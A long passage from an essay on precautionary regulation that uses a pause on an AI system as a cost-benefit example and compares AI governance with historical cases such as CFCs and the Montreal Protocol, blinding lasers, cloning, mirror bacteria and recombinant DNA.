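Suppose a one-year pause on a new AI system would cost $100 billion in lost benefits, and a disaster would cost $10 trillion. An optimist thinks the pause would lower the chance of disaster from 0.5 per cent to 0.3 per cent. A pessimist thinks it would lower it from 10 per cent to 7 per cent. The optimist expects the pause to save $20 billion, which is less than it would cost, so he should oppose it. The pessimist expects it to save $300 billion, so he should support it. The pause would break even if it lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point, and nobody can currently measure the risk that precisely.

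Now suppose that engineers could notice the failure early and shut the system down, which would limit the loss to $500 billion.

| Expected saving from a pause that costs $100 billion | Damage is permanent ($10 trillion) | Engineers can undo most of it ($500 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist (0.2 points less risk) | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| Pessimist (3 points less risk) | $300 billion | $15 billion |

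If engineers can undo most of the damage, Wildavsky's advice is sound, and even the pessimist should let the system go ahead. The pause is worthwhile only for someone who thinks the risk is fairly high and the damage would last. If a rival country would build the system during the pause, pausing hardly lowers the chance of disaster, and may raise it if that country is more careless.

The rule becomes less useful when the possible loss is human extinction. Someone who values that loss at a thousand times $10 trillion should accept the pause even if it reduces the risk by only 1 in 100,000, and could justify almost any delay by choosing a larger value. In a later article that mentions AI, *Knightian Uncertainty*, Sunstein considers cases where nobody can assign probabilities. He sees the appeal of choosing whatever avoids the worst outcome, but sees serious problems with doing so if it would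 impose high costs or eliminate possible "miracles". A pause that delays a cure for cancer also does irreversible harm, because some patients die before the cure arrives.

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible for AI if governments fully count the costs of both kinds of error. This could work with a measure cheaper than the pause. Suppose independent testing costs $5 billion and reduces the risk half as much as the pause would. If the damage would be permanent, the pessimist would expect testing to save $150 billion and the optimist $10 billion, so both should accept it.

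## Have societies accepted limits before harm appeared?

A testing rule can be worthwhile for both an optimist and a pessimist and still never become law. The ozone layer is the best-documented case for examining whether people have accepted a limit because of a forecast. Scientists predicted the damage in 1974, eleven years before anyone reported a large loss of ozone, so we can see what governments accepted at each stage of the evidence.

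### A forecast about spray cans

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are man-made gases that came into use in the 1930s. They are stable, non-toxic and fairly cheap to make, and by the early 1970s manufacturers were putting them in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and plastic foam. Benedick, who had been the chief American negotiator of the ozone treaty, told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that CFCs had passed the usual industrial safety tests, which did not cover what the gases might do thirty miles up.

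In 1973 two scientists at the University of Michigan worked out that chlorine in the stratosphere could destroy ozone in a chain reaction. This seemed unimportant, because hardly any chlorine was thought to be there. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, found a source. Neither rain nor chemical reactions remove CFCs from the lower air, so the gases drift upwards until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. Two reactions then follow:

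*Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂*

*ClO + O → Cl + O₂*

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a small amount of chlorine can destroy a lot of ozone. Ozone absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Molina and Rowland told a press conference that losing 10 per cent of the ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases a year in the United States, and they called for a boycott and a ban on CFC sprays.

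The industry responded fiercely. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science and a trade magazine that suggested the two chemists were Soviet agents. Congress held hearings in 1974 but passed neither of the two bills before it.

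American shoppers acted against CFC sprays before the government did. Nangle (1989) writes in *Stratospheric Ozone* that they turned away from aerosols and flooded Congress with letters. In June 1975, Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest maker of sprays, announced that it would give up CFCs, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. Other firms followed and advertised against their competitors' CFC sprays. Oregon passed the first state ban in June 1975 as well, and it took effect in 1977.

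The federal government was slower. In July 1975 the Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected a request to act because it thought there was too little evidence. The National Academy of Sciences supported the chemists' hypothesis in September 1976 but advised the government to wait before regulating. Resources for the Future's *Aerosol Sprays* gives the academy's best estimate, an eventual loss of about 7 per cent of the ozone if releases continued at the 1973 rate. The loss would begin at about 0.1 per cent a year, so a short delay would do little damage. Nangle cites one estimate that each 1 per cent of ozone lost would increase skin cancer by 4 per cent, so a 7 per cent loss would eventually increase it by about 28 per cent.

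In March 1978 three federal agencies ordered an end to non-essential CFC sprays, and the first stage took effect that October. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that CFC releases from sprays had already fallen 41 per cent, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. Nobody had yet measured an ozone loss that could be traced to CFCs, and doctors had not identified any patient harmed by such a loss.

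This is good evidence that a credible warning can be enough for people to accept limits, but they had to give up little. Deodorant works just as well from a pump or a stick, and the replacement propellants were so much cheaper that Mexico's spray makers switched too. The agencies also exempted sprays they considered essential, including some inhaled medicines. Americans had shown that they would make a small sacrifice, changing brands, because of a forecast.

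European governments had the same forecast but did much less. Canada and Sweden moved to ban CFC sprays, but Benedick writes that the European Community, the world's largest producer of the gases, showed "scant interest". *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019) recounts that the Community took until 1980 to adopt a 30 per cent cut in CFC use in sprays from 1976 levels. European manufacturers denied that they had alternatives while selling CFC-free sprays in the United States. Benedick says company executives often sat on official delegations, and that his team once came across a Community negotiating instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer.

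The United States and Europe had the same scientific evidence about CFCs, so the strength of the warning can't explain why they responded differently. Producers had more influence over the European position, and in America some large firms had broken with their industry. The United States went ahead with its ban even though European competitors could keep using CFCs, a small counterexample to the claim that no country will limit itself while its rivals don't.

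The American effort then stalled. In October 1980 the EPA gave notice of a possible freeze on the other uses of CFCs, such as refrigeration, which had no ready substitutes. It never finished the rule. An academy report in 1982 suggested the threat might be smaller than scientists had thought, and in 1983 the EPA told Congress it had no immediate plans to go further. These other uses grew, and by 1986 world production of the two main CFCs was nearly back to its 1974 peak of more than 700 million kilograms.

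In 1977, during the period of alarm, Congress had instructed the EPA to propose rules for anything that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and endanger the public. The agency didn't have to find that the harm had occurred. The law was still in force when the EPA stopped work, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued under it. In a settlement, the EPA agreed to propose rules or justify inaction by May 1987, a deadline that was later extended.

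### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In March 1985 governments in Vienna signed a convention on ozone that committed them mainly to research and sharing information. They had failed to agree on a worldwide ban on non-essential sprays. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had dropped by about 30 per cent each October. *The Antarctic ozone hole* (Douglass, Newman and Solomon, 2014) describes the loss as unexpected in its size, place, season and timing. Satellite maps soon showed a hole over the whole region.

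Nobody lived under the Antarctic ozone hole, and nobody was known to have been hurt by it. It was a visible sign of harm, which newspapers could print as a picture, rather than visible harm as defined so far. Scientists still disagreed about whether CFCs or air movements had caused it.

Governments began negotiating a treaty on CFCs in late 1986. The United States wanted cuts of up to 95 per cent, with support from Canada and the Nordic countries, while the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union resisted. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to freezing the production and use of the main CFCs and then halving both by the end of the 1990s.

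A research aircraft was flying into the ozone hole that same day. Its readings, printed in the chemistry magazine C&EN (1988), show chlorine monoxide, a product of the first reaction above, rising to about 500 times its normal level as ozone plummeted. The expedition announced preliminary results about two weeks later. In March 1988 an international panel confirmed that CFCs and related gases were responsible, and found that ozone had also thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. In July, Physics Today's *Ozone Depletion at the Poles* (1988) reported that the data "leave no doubt" about the man-made cause. The treaty therefore preceded firm attribution by about six months.

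Participants in the treaty negotiations and others who have written about the treaty disagree about how much the ozone hole mattered. Benedick says the treaty rested on unproven theory, because most scientists then considered the hole an anomaly that didn't fit their models. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* says the hole spurred governments to adopt controls, and *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol* calls it a focusing event. Douglass and her colleagues take a middle position, calling it "a vivid backdrop to the negotiations".

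The timing suggests that the ozone hole deserves much of the credit. In March 1985 governments could not agree on banning hairspray propellants, but thirty months later they agreed to halve production of CFCs for all uses. Other things had changed as well, though. According to National Academies material on the talks, interest in regulation revived largely because CFC production had started growing again. The EPA also faced a court deadline.

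The ozone hole doesn't seem to have made ozone a leading public concern. In *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, Pielke cites an American poll from the winter of 1987–88 that ranked ozone depletion fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, with fewer than half of the respondents expressing serious concern. The Senate ratified the treaty unanimously a few weeks later. The issue's low priority among the public did not prevent a strong measure, probably because hardly any voters opposed it and the officials and scientists involved were alarmed.

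Pielke puts more weight on substitutes. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, identified a replacement for its refrigerant in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. In 1987 a team of experts working with the EPA estimated that substitutes would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. If a refrigerator needs 200 grams, the CFC costs 30 cents at $1.50 a kilogram, and a substitute at five times the price costs $1.50. Even if redesigning the compressor added several dollars, a household would hardly notice. A rule that forced everyone to switch could also create a market for DuPont's replacement.

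DuPont still waited for proof before giving up CFCs. NJIT records that in March 1988 DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making them. Three weeks later, after the international panel had reported, the company announced that it would phase them out. Governments then strengthened the treaty repeatedly, and by 2017 countries had phased out 99 per cent of the substances it controlled.

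Americans gave up CFC sprays on theory alone, and the world accepted a research agreement on the same basis. The commitment to halve production followed a visible sign whose cause was still disputed, and the complete phase-out followed proof. People accepted heavier burdens as the evidence became firmer. This roughly fits the view that oversight follows visible harm, except that no identifiable victim appeared. Defenders of early warnings can reply that the later steps would have been much harder without the earlier ones, because the spray ban and the 1977 law had kept the research and the legal pressure going.

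The case also bears on whether early control is usually a mistake. According to Benedick, chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled from its natural level, with no effect on ozone, before it crossed a threshold and the ozone collapsed. Regulators who waited for harm before acting would have discovered it late, and the two main CFCs stay in the air for about 50 and 100 years. In a simulation that Douglass and her colleagues describe, CFC use kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and severe ozone loss covered the entire globe by 2060.

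### Lasers, cloning and mirror bacteria

Armies have used lasers for decades to measure distances and guide bombs. By the late 1980s, several were also developing lasers that could permanently blind enemy soldiers. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross then brought together doctors, lawyers and weapons specialists to study it. In 1995, Human Rights Watch publicised American programmes, and a Chinese company offered a portable blinding laser for sale.

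In October 1995, a United Nations conference in Vienna adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. No army was known to have used such a weapon on a large scale. The United States had opposed a ban until that September. The US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser system around the same time, so the limit constrained at least one military. More than 100 countries have since joined the protocol.

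The ban on blinding lasers is narrow, because it permits lasers that dazzle people temporarily or damage optical equipment. Armies gave up little by accepting it, as they had many other ways to disable a soldier. Nobody had yet used lasers to blind people in a war, but everyone knew what blindness was, and eye specialists could say what a laser of a given power would do to a retina. The harm was therefore much more certain than one predicted by a computer model of the stratosphere.

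The science of human cloning was less certain, but the reaction was stronger. In February 1997 Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within days a poll for CNN and Time found that 7 per cent of Americans would clone themselves if they could, and that about three-quarters thought human cloning was against God's will. President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning within two weeks. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against it for signature in January 1998, and Britain outlawed reproductive cloning in 2001.

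In 2001, 88 per cent of Americans told Gallup that cloning humans was morally wrong, and the figure stayed at about 80 per cent or more over the next two decades. This is unusually steady for opinion about a new technology, and it fits the idea that a moral objection doesn't depend on continuing fear of accidents.

The United States never passed a federal ban on reproductive cloning, despite overwhelming support for one. The House of Representatives approved bans in 2001 and 2003, but both bills would also have forbidden cloning embryos for medical research. Many senators wanted to allow that research, so the Senate passed neither bill.

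Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby, but it is hard to know how much of this is due to laws against human cloning. Few people wanted the procedure, and those who want a child have other ways to have one. Cloning was also dangerous. Dolly the cloned sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts.

The warning about mirror bacteria came earlier in the technology's development than either of these. Many molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but life uses only one form of each. Proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it.

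In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life, could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. In the article and an accompanying technical report of about 300 pages, they recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed that they would be safe. They thought that making one was at least a decade away. Some of them had worked toward making mirror life, including Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, who had given up her plans for a mirror cell.

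In 2025 scientists met in Paris, Manchester and Singapore to discuss which research on mirror life to restrict, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. Some chemists objected that broad limits would obstruct work on mirror-image proteins, which might make longer-lasting medicines and can be produced without a living mirror cell. At the end of 2025 the restraint was still voluntary. The episode is encouraging for people who trust early warnings, because researchers gave up something they had wanted to make, as biologists did for a time with recombinant DNA in the 1970s. It is not yet known what a company or an army would do if mirror bacteria became easy to make and useful.

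### Warnings that brought little

Yandell Henderson's 1925 warning about leaded petrol was as specific as Molina and Rowland's, and he had more visible evidence than they did because workers had died making the additive. The limits on leaded petrol nevertheless lasted only about a year.

One difference is who owned the alternative. General Motors' own researchers knew that mixing alcohol into petrol also prevented knocking, but the company could not patent such an old and common substance, whereas it could control the lead additive. DuPont was in the opposite position in the 1980s, because its patents on CFCs were old and its new patents were on the replacements. DuPont had also made tetraethyl lead in the 1920s, so a difference in corporate character is unlikely to explain the contrast. Motorists had no easy way to act on the warning either, because they could not tell from a car's exhaust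 what the lead was doing to them, and no big oil company gained by advertising against it as Johnson Wax did with sprays.

Nanotechnology, the making of materials and devices at the scale of a few billionths of a metre, is a different kind of failure. In the early 2000s it attracted two separate warnings. One, which the engineer Eric Drexler had raised in 1986, was that tiny machines might copy themselves without limit and consume the living world. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy included it among the dangers that led him to propose abandoning whole lines of research. "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment," he wrote (quoted in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken*, 2022). The other warning was that ordinary nanoparticles, already on sale in sunscreen and cosmetics, might damage the lungs or other organs.

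A Canadian campaign group called for a moratorium on synthetic nanoparticles. Excitement about nanotechnology led the US Congress in 2003 to authorise about $3.7 billion for research over four years, including some for studying its social effects. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommended more testing rather than a general moratorium. Berkeley, California, required companies to disclose their use of nanoparticles, and the European Union later required labels on cosmetics that contain them. American surveys at the time found that most people had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology.

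In 2006 about a hundred people in Germany had trouble breathing after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. The spray contained no nanoparticles, but until tests showed this, the cases looked like the harm that campaigners had predicted from nanomaterials. An immediate German ban on nanomaterials would not have addressed the cause.

Nanotechnology did not produce self-replicating machines, and Drexler himself said in 2004 that nobody needed to build them to get its benefits. It would therefore be unfair to say that people foolishly ignored a warning about it. Evidence of danger from some particles, such as long carbon nanotubes, led to precautions specific to those materials. Wildavsky would have called this a success for trial and error.

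### What the cases have in common

The table compares the cases at the point when people had to decide. CFCs appear twice because the decisions of 1978 and 1987 rested on different evidence.

| Case | Evidence at the decision | Who moved first | Cost and substitutes | Did the limit bind anyone? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC sprays, US, 1975–78 | Forecast with laboratory support | Shoppers, Johnson Wax, Oregon | Very low, with cheaper substitutes | Yes, spray makers | Yes |
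| All main uses of CFCs, 1987 | Measured ozone loss of disputed cause, no known victims | US, Canada, Nordic countries | Moderate, with substitutes on the way | Yes, the main producing countries | Yes, and governments tightened it |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Forecast of use in war, but well-understood injuries | Sweden, Switzerland, the Red Cross | Low, since armies had other weapons | Yes, a few weapons programmes | Yes, so far |
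| Human cloning, from 1997 | Success in sheep, forecast for humans | Political leaders, with strong public support | Low, with other ways to have children | A few researchers and clinics | Yes, though without a US federal ban |
| Mirror bacteria, from 2024 | Forecast | Scientists in the field | Low so far, with other ways to make mirror molecules | Only voluntarily | Too early to tell |
| Leaded petrol, 1924–26 | Factory deaths, forecast for the street | New York City, Philadelphia, New Jersey | High for the makers, who could not patent alcohol | Yes, briefly | No |
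| Nanotechnology, 2000s | Forecast with some laboratory findings | Campaign groups | Potentially high, with no general substitute | Hardly anyone | Some disclosure and labelling rules did |

The quality of the warning doesn't explain very well why some efforts to set early limits succeeded and others failed. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, makes a similar point by comparing ozone with global warming. Ozone science developed late and protection came quickly, but governments haven't brought warming under control despite many decades of research on carbon dioxide and the climate.

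The sacrifice a limit required is a better guide to whether it held. No large industry or large part of the public in these cases permanently gave up something valuable because of a forecast alone. The limits that held either required little sacrifice, like those on sprays and lasers, or applied to things that few people wanted. The Montreal Protocol demanded the most of the successful limits, but by 1987 there was already a visible sign of ozone loss, and substitutes were in development. Societies have thus accepted precautionary oversight several times, but these cases offer little evidence that they accept it when it requires large sacrifices.

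### The technologies nobody built

Seven well-known cases are too few to answer the question. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher who wrote *Paths Untaken*, has tried to collect a wider set of cases of restraint, including obscure ones. In a comment on a related investigation, he described a list of about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, held back or abandoned, and said many of them needed much more analysis.

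Societies have abandoned or restricted a wide range of technologies. Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. The Soviet Union cancelled an early version of the internet. The United States gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft, and Japan's rulers restricted firearms for about 250 years.

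Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is. History books cover the weapons people built far more than the ones they decided against, which may have left no record. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even though those who abandoned it may have thought it would.

It is just as easy to mistake abandoned technologies for examples of restraint, since many disappeared for ordinary economic reasons that had little to do with caution. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century because buyers considered petrol engines more masculine, but a much simpler explanation is that batteries at the time were heavy and gave a short range. A nuclear-powered aircraft would have needed heavy shielding to protect its crew, and this engineering problem may explain its cancellation better than restraint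 does. Maas accepts that motives are hard to separate and that some projects ended because of cost or political infighting.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* uses a stricter category, "resisted technological temptations". In these cases, people had a strong incentive to go ahead but held back out of concern for harms that would not soon fall on themselves, such as risks to distant people. One of its cases is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. The CFC spray ban fits this category weakly, because there was little temptation to keep selling the sprays once shoppers had turned away. Mirror bacteria may fit it later, if making them becomes profitable.

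We could not work out how often warnings succeed from a perfect list of successes, because nobody has counted the warnings. Suppose that 20 of Maas's 160 cases pass the stricter test. If experts gave serious warnings about 40 technologies, restraint followed half the time, but if they gave warnings about 2,000, it followed 1 per cent of the time. The list can therefore show that restraint is possible but not that it is likely. Even if we knew the success rate, we would not know whether the restraint was wise, since some abandoned technologies might have done a great deal of good.

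### How AI compares

AI resembles the successful cases in some useful ways. Only a few companies can train frontier systems, because training them takes enormous amounts of specialised computing equipment. CFC production was also concentrated. A reader's comment under Pielke's essay quotes Pieter Winsemius, a former Dutch environment minister, as saying in 1988 that only 38 companies in the world made CFCs and that "you can put them all in one room". AI experts are warning about their own field, as biologists did about mirror bacteria. Some proposed measures, such as disclosure or testing, would cost little compared with the industry's revenue, so they might pass as the ban on CFC sprays did.

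Maas lists other features that seem to have helped countries hold back on their own, including a long period of development with no profitable product, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. He finds these absent or weaker in AI. Each generation of AI systems makes money that can pay for the next, and every new customer makes it harder to stop development, whereas nobody can make money from a mirror bacterium until one exists.

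AI also lacks a good substitute. Narrower systems could do some of the same jobs, such as reading X-rays or translating letters, but a company that wants one system for almost any office task has no equivalent of the pump spray. For the same reason, it is hard to find an AI company in DuPont's position, with a safer product ready that would sell better if a rule removed the old one. A firm well ahead in making AI systems safe might be in that position if regulators could measure safety well enough to base the rule on it.

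CFCs were easier to measure than AI. Governments could count the kilograms that each factory produced, and scientists could check those figures by sampling the air. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which gave reluctant governments a reason to join. Officials can count the chips in a data centre and restrict chip exports, but the same chips run both harmless and dangerous systems, and better methods let developers do more with fewer chips.

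Military value may be the largest difference between these cases and AI. Armies gave up blinding lasers because they expected to lose little, whereas governments expect AI to improve intelligence, logistics, cyber operations and weapons. A ban on one particular use, such as letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, would resemble the laser protocol. A long pause on frontier AI would be closer to asking countries in 1975 to give up CFCs in refrigeration as well as in hairspray, before DuPont had a substitute to sell.

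## What has reversed acceptance in the past

Governments tightened the limits on CFCs over time but loosened those on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different species. Biologists stopped some of their own experiments in 1974, the American government set strict rules in 1976, and by about 1982 it had dropped most of them. Acceptance of a technology can also reverse, as it did with test-tube babies, nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

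### A pause by the scientists themselves

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing an experiment that might have put DNA from the virus SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* is a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that Berg consulted other scientists and then postponed that part of the work. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American research of this kind, during the dispute that followed.

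By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made it much easier to cut and join DNA. Berg and six colleagues met in April 1974, and in July they published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The group had no evidence that such experiments had hurt anyone, or even that they could do harm. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all scientists observed the pause.

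In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to end the pause. Berg chose the guests for their expertise. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate this work alone, but the participants never formally discussed it. James Watson, who had helped write the call for the pause, now wanted to end it without strict categories of risk.

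On the third evening, a law professor described how an injured laboratory worker might sue, and suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over the scientists' research. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards, and only four or five people, including Watson, opposed the final statement. So the scientists accepted limits because they feared both the hazard and having someone else write the rules.

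NIH turned the agreement into detailed guidelines in 1976. Laboratories had to meet one of four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out (P4). For riskier work they also had to use weakened bacteria. At the middle level of this biological containment, only one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. A spill of two teaspoons of dense culture, which holds roughly 10 billion bacteria, would therefore leave about 100 alive. A researcher who broke the rules could lose an NIH grant, but the rules did not bind private companies.

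### Cambridge sets its own rules

The scientists left Asilomar thinking they had calmed the public. Time's *Doomsday* reports that they had alarmed it instead, and that newspapers which had paid little attention to the subject began printing scare headlines.

In June 1976 a Boston newspaper ran a cover story about a P3 laboratory that Harvard wanted to build in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting with Harvard, turned a question about research policy into one about public health. Vellucci asked why anyone would put such a laboratory in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. When a biochemist told him the work was safe, he recalled waking up as a boy to find millions of dead fish in the Charles River.

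The city council halted the research in July and appointed a citizens' board to study the danger. Scheffler puts the halt at three months, while *A Controversy On Tape*, a German history of the dispute, puts it at half a year. The board had nine members, including clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders, and questioned experts on both sides for five months. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra restrictions and health monitoring for researchers. The city then banned P4 work and set up a committee to supervise the rest. David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize winner at MIT, complained that he could not do experiments that NIH allowed.

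This is some of the better evidence for deliberation. The board's members had no grants to lose, and after hearing months of argument they chose a policy stricter than the scientists wanted but far short of a ban.

### Congress gives up

In 1977, several members of Congress wanted a national law on recombinant DNA research. A bill sponsored by Senator Edward Kennedy would have created a national commission of eleven people, six of them not biologists. Fields quotes the objection that the bill's local committees would give "too much authority to lay people" (*Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*). In June, 137 scientists at a conference signed a letter to Congress against the bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. The same annual conference had asked for an inquiry into the hazards of the research four years earlier.

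Besides opposing regulation, universities tried to shape it. Harvard hired a lobbyist and drafted its own bill, which would have let federal rules override local ones like those in Cambridge. In *Playing to Win* (1978), Chira reported that a congressional aide called the bill then before the House "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form". Environmental groups wanted cities and states to keep the power to set stricter rules.

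In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memo from inside the House subcommittee in charge, Zimmerman says no one had ever disputed the safety standards, since everyone expected to use the NIH guidelines. The 1977 bills had failed because of amendments about administrative procedure. He proposed a simple two-year law that would extend the guidelines to companies, with fines of $5,000. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) adds that the chairmen of the House committee and its subcommittee disliked each other. Kennedy put off action in September 1977, and neither his bill nor the simpler one became law.

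West Germany's research minister began seeking a law on genetic engineering in 1978. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* reports that he failed in 1980 because research organisations fiercely resisted it.

### Why the rules loosened

NIH first relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines substantially at the end of 1978. By 1982 it had handed most of the remaining supervision to committees at the laboratories. People have attributed this to reassuring experiments, the lack of accidents, useful products and lobbying. The order of events helps to distinguish between these explanations.

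| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1977 | Specialists in infectious disease meet at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and largely dismiss the fear that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could become an epidemic germ |
| September 1977 | Kennedy puts off action on his bill |
| Late 1977 | Scientists announce the first human hormone made in bacteria, somatostatin |
| September 1978 | A company announces human insulin made in bacteria |
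| End of 1978 | NIH substantially relaxes its guidelines |
| Early 1979 | NIH scientists publish the most direct test of the danger, in mice |
| 1982 | Insulin from bacteria goes on sale |

Insulin came too late to explain why the bills failed, and patients could not buy it until most of the rules were gone. The expectation of such products may have mattered earlier, because scientists cited it when they argued against legislation.

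Many scientists changed their minds because of the evidence on K-12. Roy Curtiss, a bacteriologist who had answered the 1974 letter with a 16-page memo calling for tighter restrictions, later decided that experiments with K-12 were harmless. He then argued for looser containment and questioned the stricter bills in Congress. As a researcher, he would benefit from looser rules, but he had begun as one of the most cautious people in the field and had pledged to stop some of his own experiments.

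The absence of accidents was weaker evidence than it sounded. By late 1977 scientists could point to more than 250 studies without any sign of harm. If each study carried the same chance *p* of causing harm, the chance of seeing none in 250 would be:

*(1 − p)²⁵⁰*

If each study independently has a probability *p* of causing harm, the chance that 250 studies cause none stays above 5 per cent until *p* reaches about 1.2 per cent. A record of 250 studies without harm was therefore still compatible with harm in one study out of every 100, and it provided almost no evidence about a catastrophe that might happen once in 10,000. The scientists at Asilomar had also noticed that the experiments they restricted were often the ones that could have measured the risk.

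Some of the direct tests were also ambiguous. In the mouse experiment, scientists put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12. NIH's scientists found the results reassuring, but critics thought some of the results pointed to danger. In December 1979 a microbiologist on NIH's advisory committee objected that weakened strains had survived in people at higher levels than expected, and that nobody had tested whether they passed genes to the main gut bacteria.

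The historian Susan Wright has argued that, because so much remained uncertain, the influence of leading researchers and industry must explain the relaxation. Britain's experience gives her argument some support. Trade unions had seats on its supervisory committee, and British policy differed from American policy until 1978, when worries about international competition brought the two together. But Wright's explanation leaves room for the evidence to have mattered too, since lobbyists would have found it much harder to persuade Congress if even one laboratory worker had died.

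LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the caution set research back by two or three years at most. He thinks the main flaw was that the 1976 guidelines had no clear procedure for revising them, so any proposal to relax them looked like a violation. This resembles Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable, applied to the regulation rather than the technology.

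### When companies wanted the rules

Public concern lasted longer than expert concern. In 1981 the Genetics Institute, a new company, wanted to open a laboratory in Somerville, next to Cambridge, and one of its founders said he would swallow anything it made. About 200 residents came to a meeting. According to Scheffler, an alderman asked the scientists how they expected Somerville to feel about work that had scared their own profession only five years earlier. The company gave up on the site, then met hundreds of worried residents in Boston, and settled in Cambridge in 1982.

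By then companies had begun to see the strict Cambridge rules as an advantage. When the Swiss-based company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, its managers concluded that Cambridge had already been through its dispute over regulation, while nearby cities were unpredictable. Biogen's enquiry also revealed that a 1978 ordinance had repealed the Cambridge rules by accident. The company helped the city write new ones. It agreed to be inspected and to pay for the inspections, but resisted a full annual review of its permit because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building.

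The council passed the new ordinance in 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against. When Biogen asked to expand in 1982, no citizens came to object. Cambridge had been losing factories for decades, and a new state law had just limited its taxes on homes, so the city welcomed the company's jobs and tax payments. The head of the Genetics Institute recalled Vellucci telling him privately before a hearing, "I'm going to roast you [...] but don't worry I want you here."

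Scheffler counts ninety communities around Boston that had such rules by 2024, and the area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. The rules clearly did not drive the industry away, and they may have helped by making investment predictable. They were probably not the main attraction, since Biogen stressed in its own documents the importance of being close to Harvard and MIT.

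### Test-tube babies and the 14-day limit

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb, gained acceptance much faster. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought it was against God's will. Critics also feared that the babies would be deformed. Louise Brown, the first child conceived through IVF, was born healthy in England on 25 July 1978. A Gallup poll a few weeks later found that about 60 per cent of Americans favoured the procedure and more than half would consider using it if they could not otherwise have a child.

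The polls used different questions, so they do not measure the size of the change. They do cast doubt on the idea that moral objections are the kind that last. Most Americans raised the same objection to human cloning, and their opposition has lasted, but no healthy cloned baby has yet been born. If a couple had one and were grateful, attitudes to cloning might change too.

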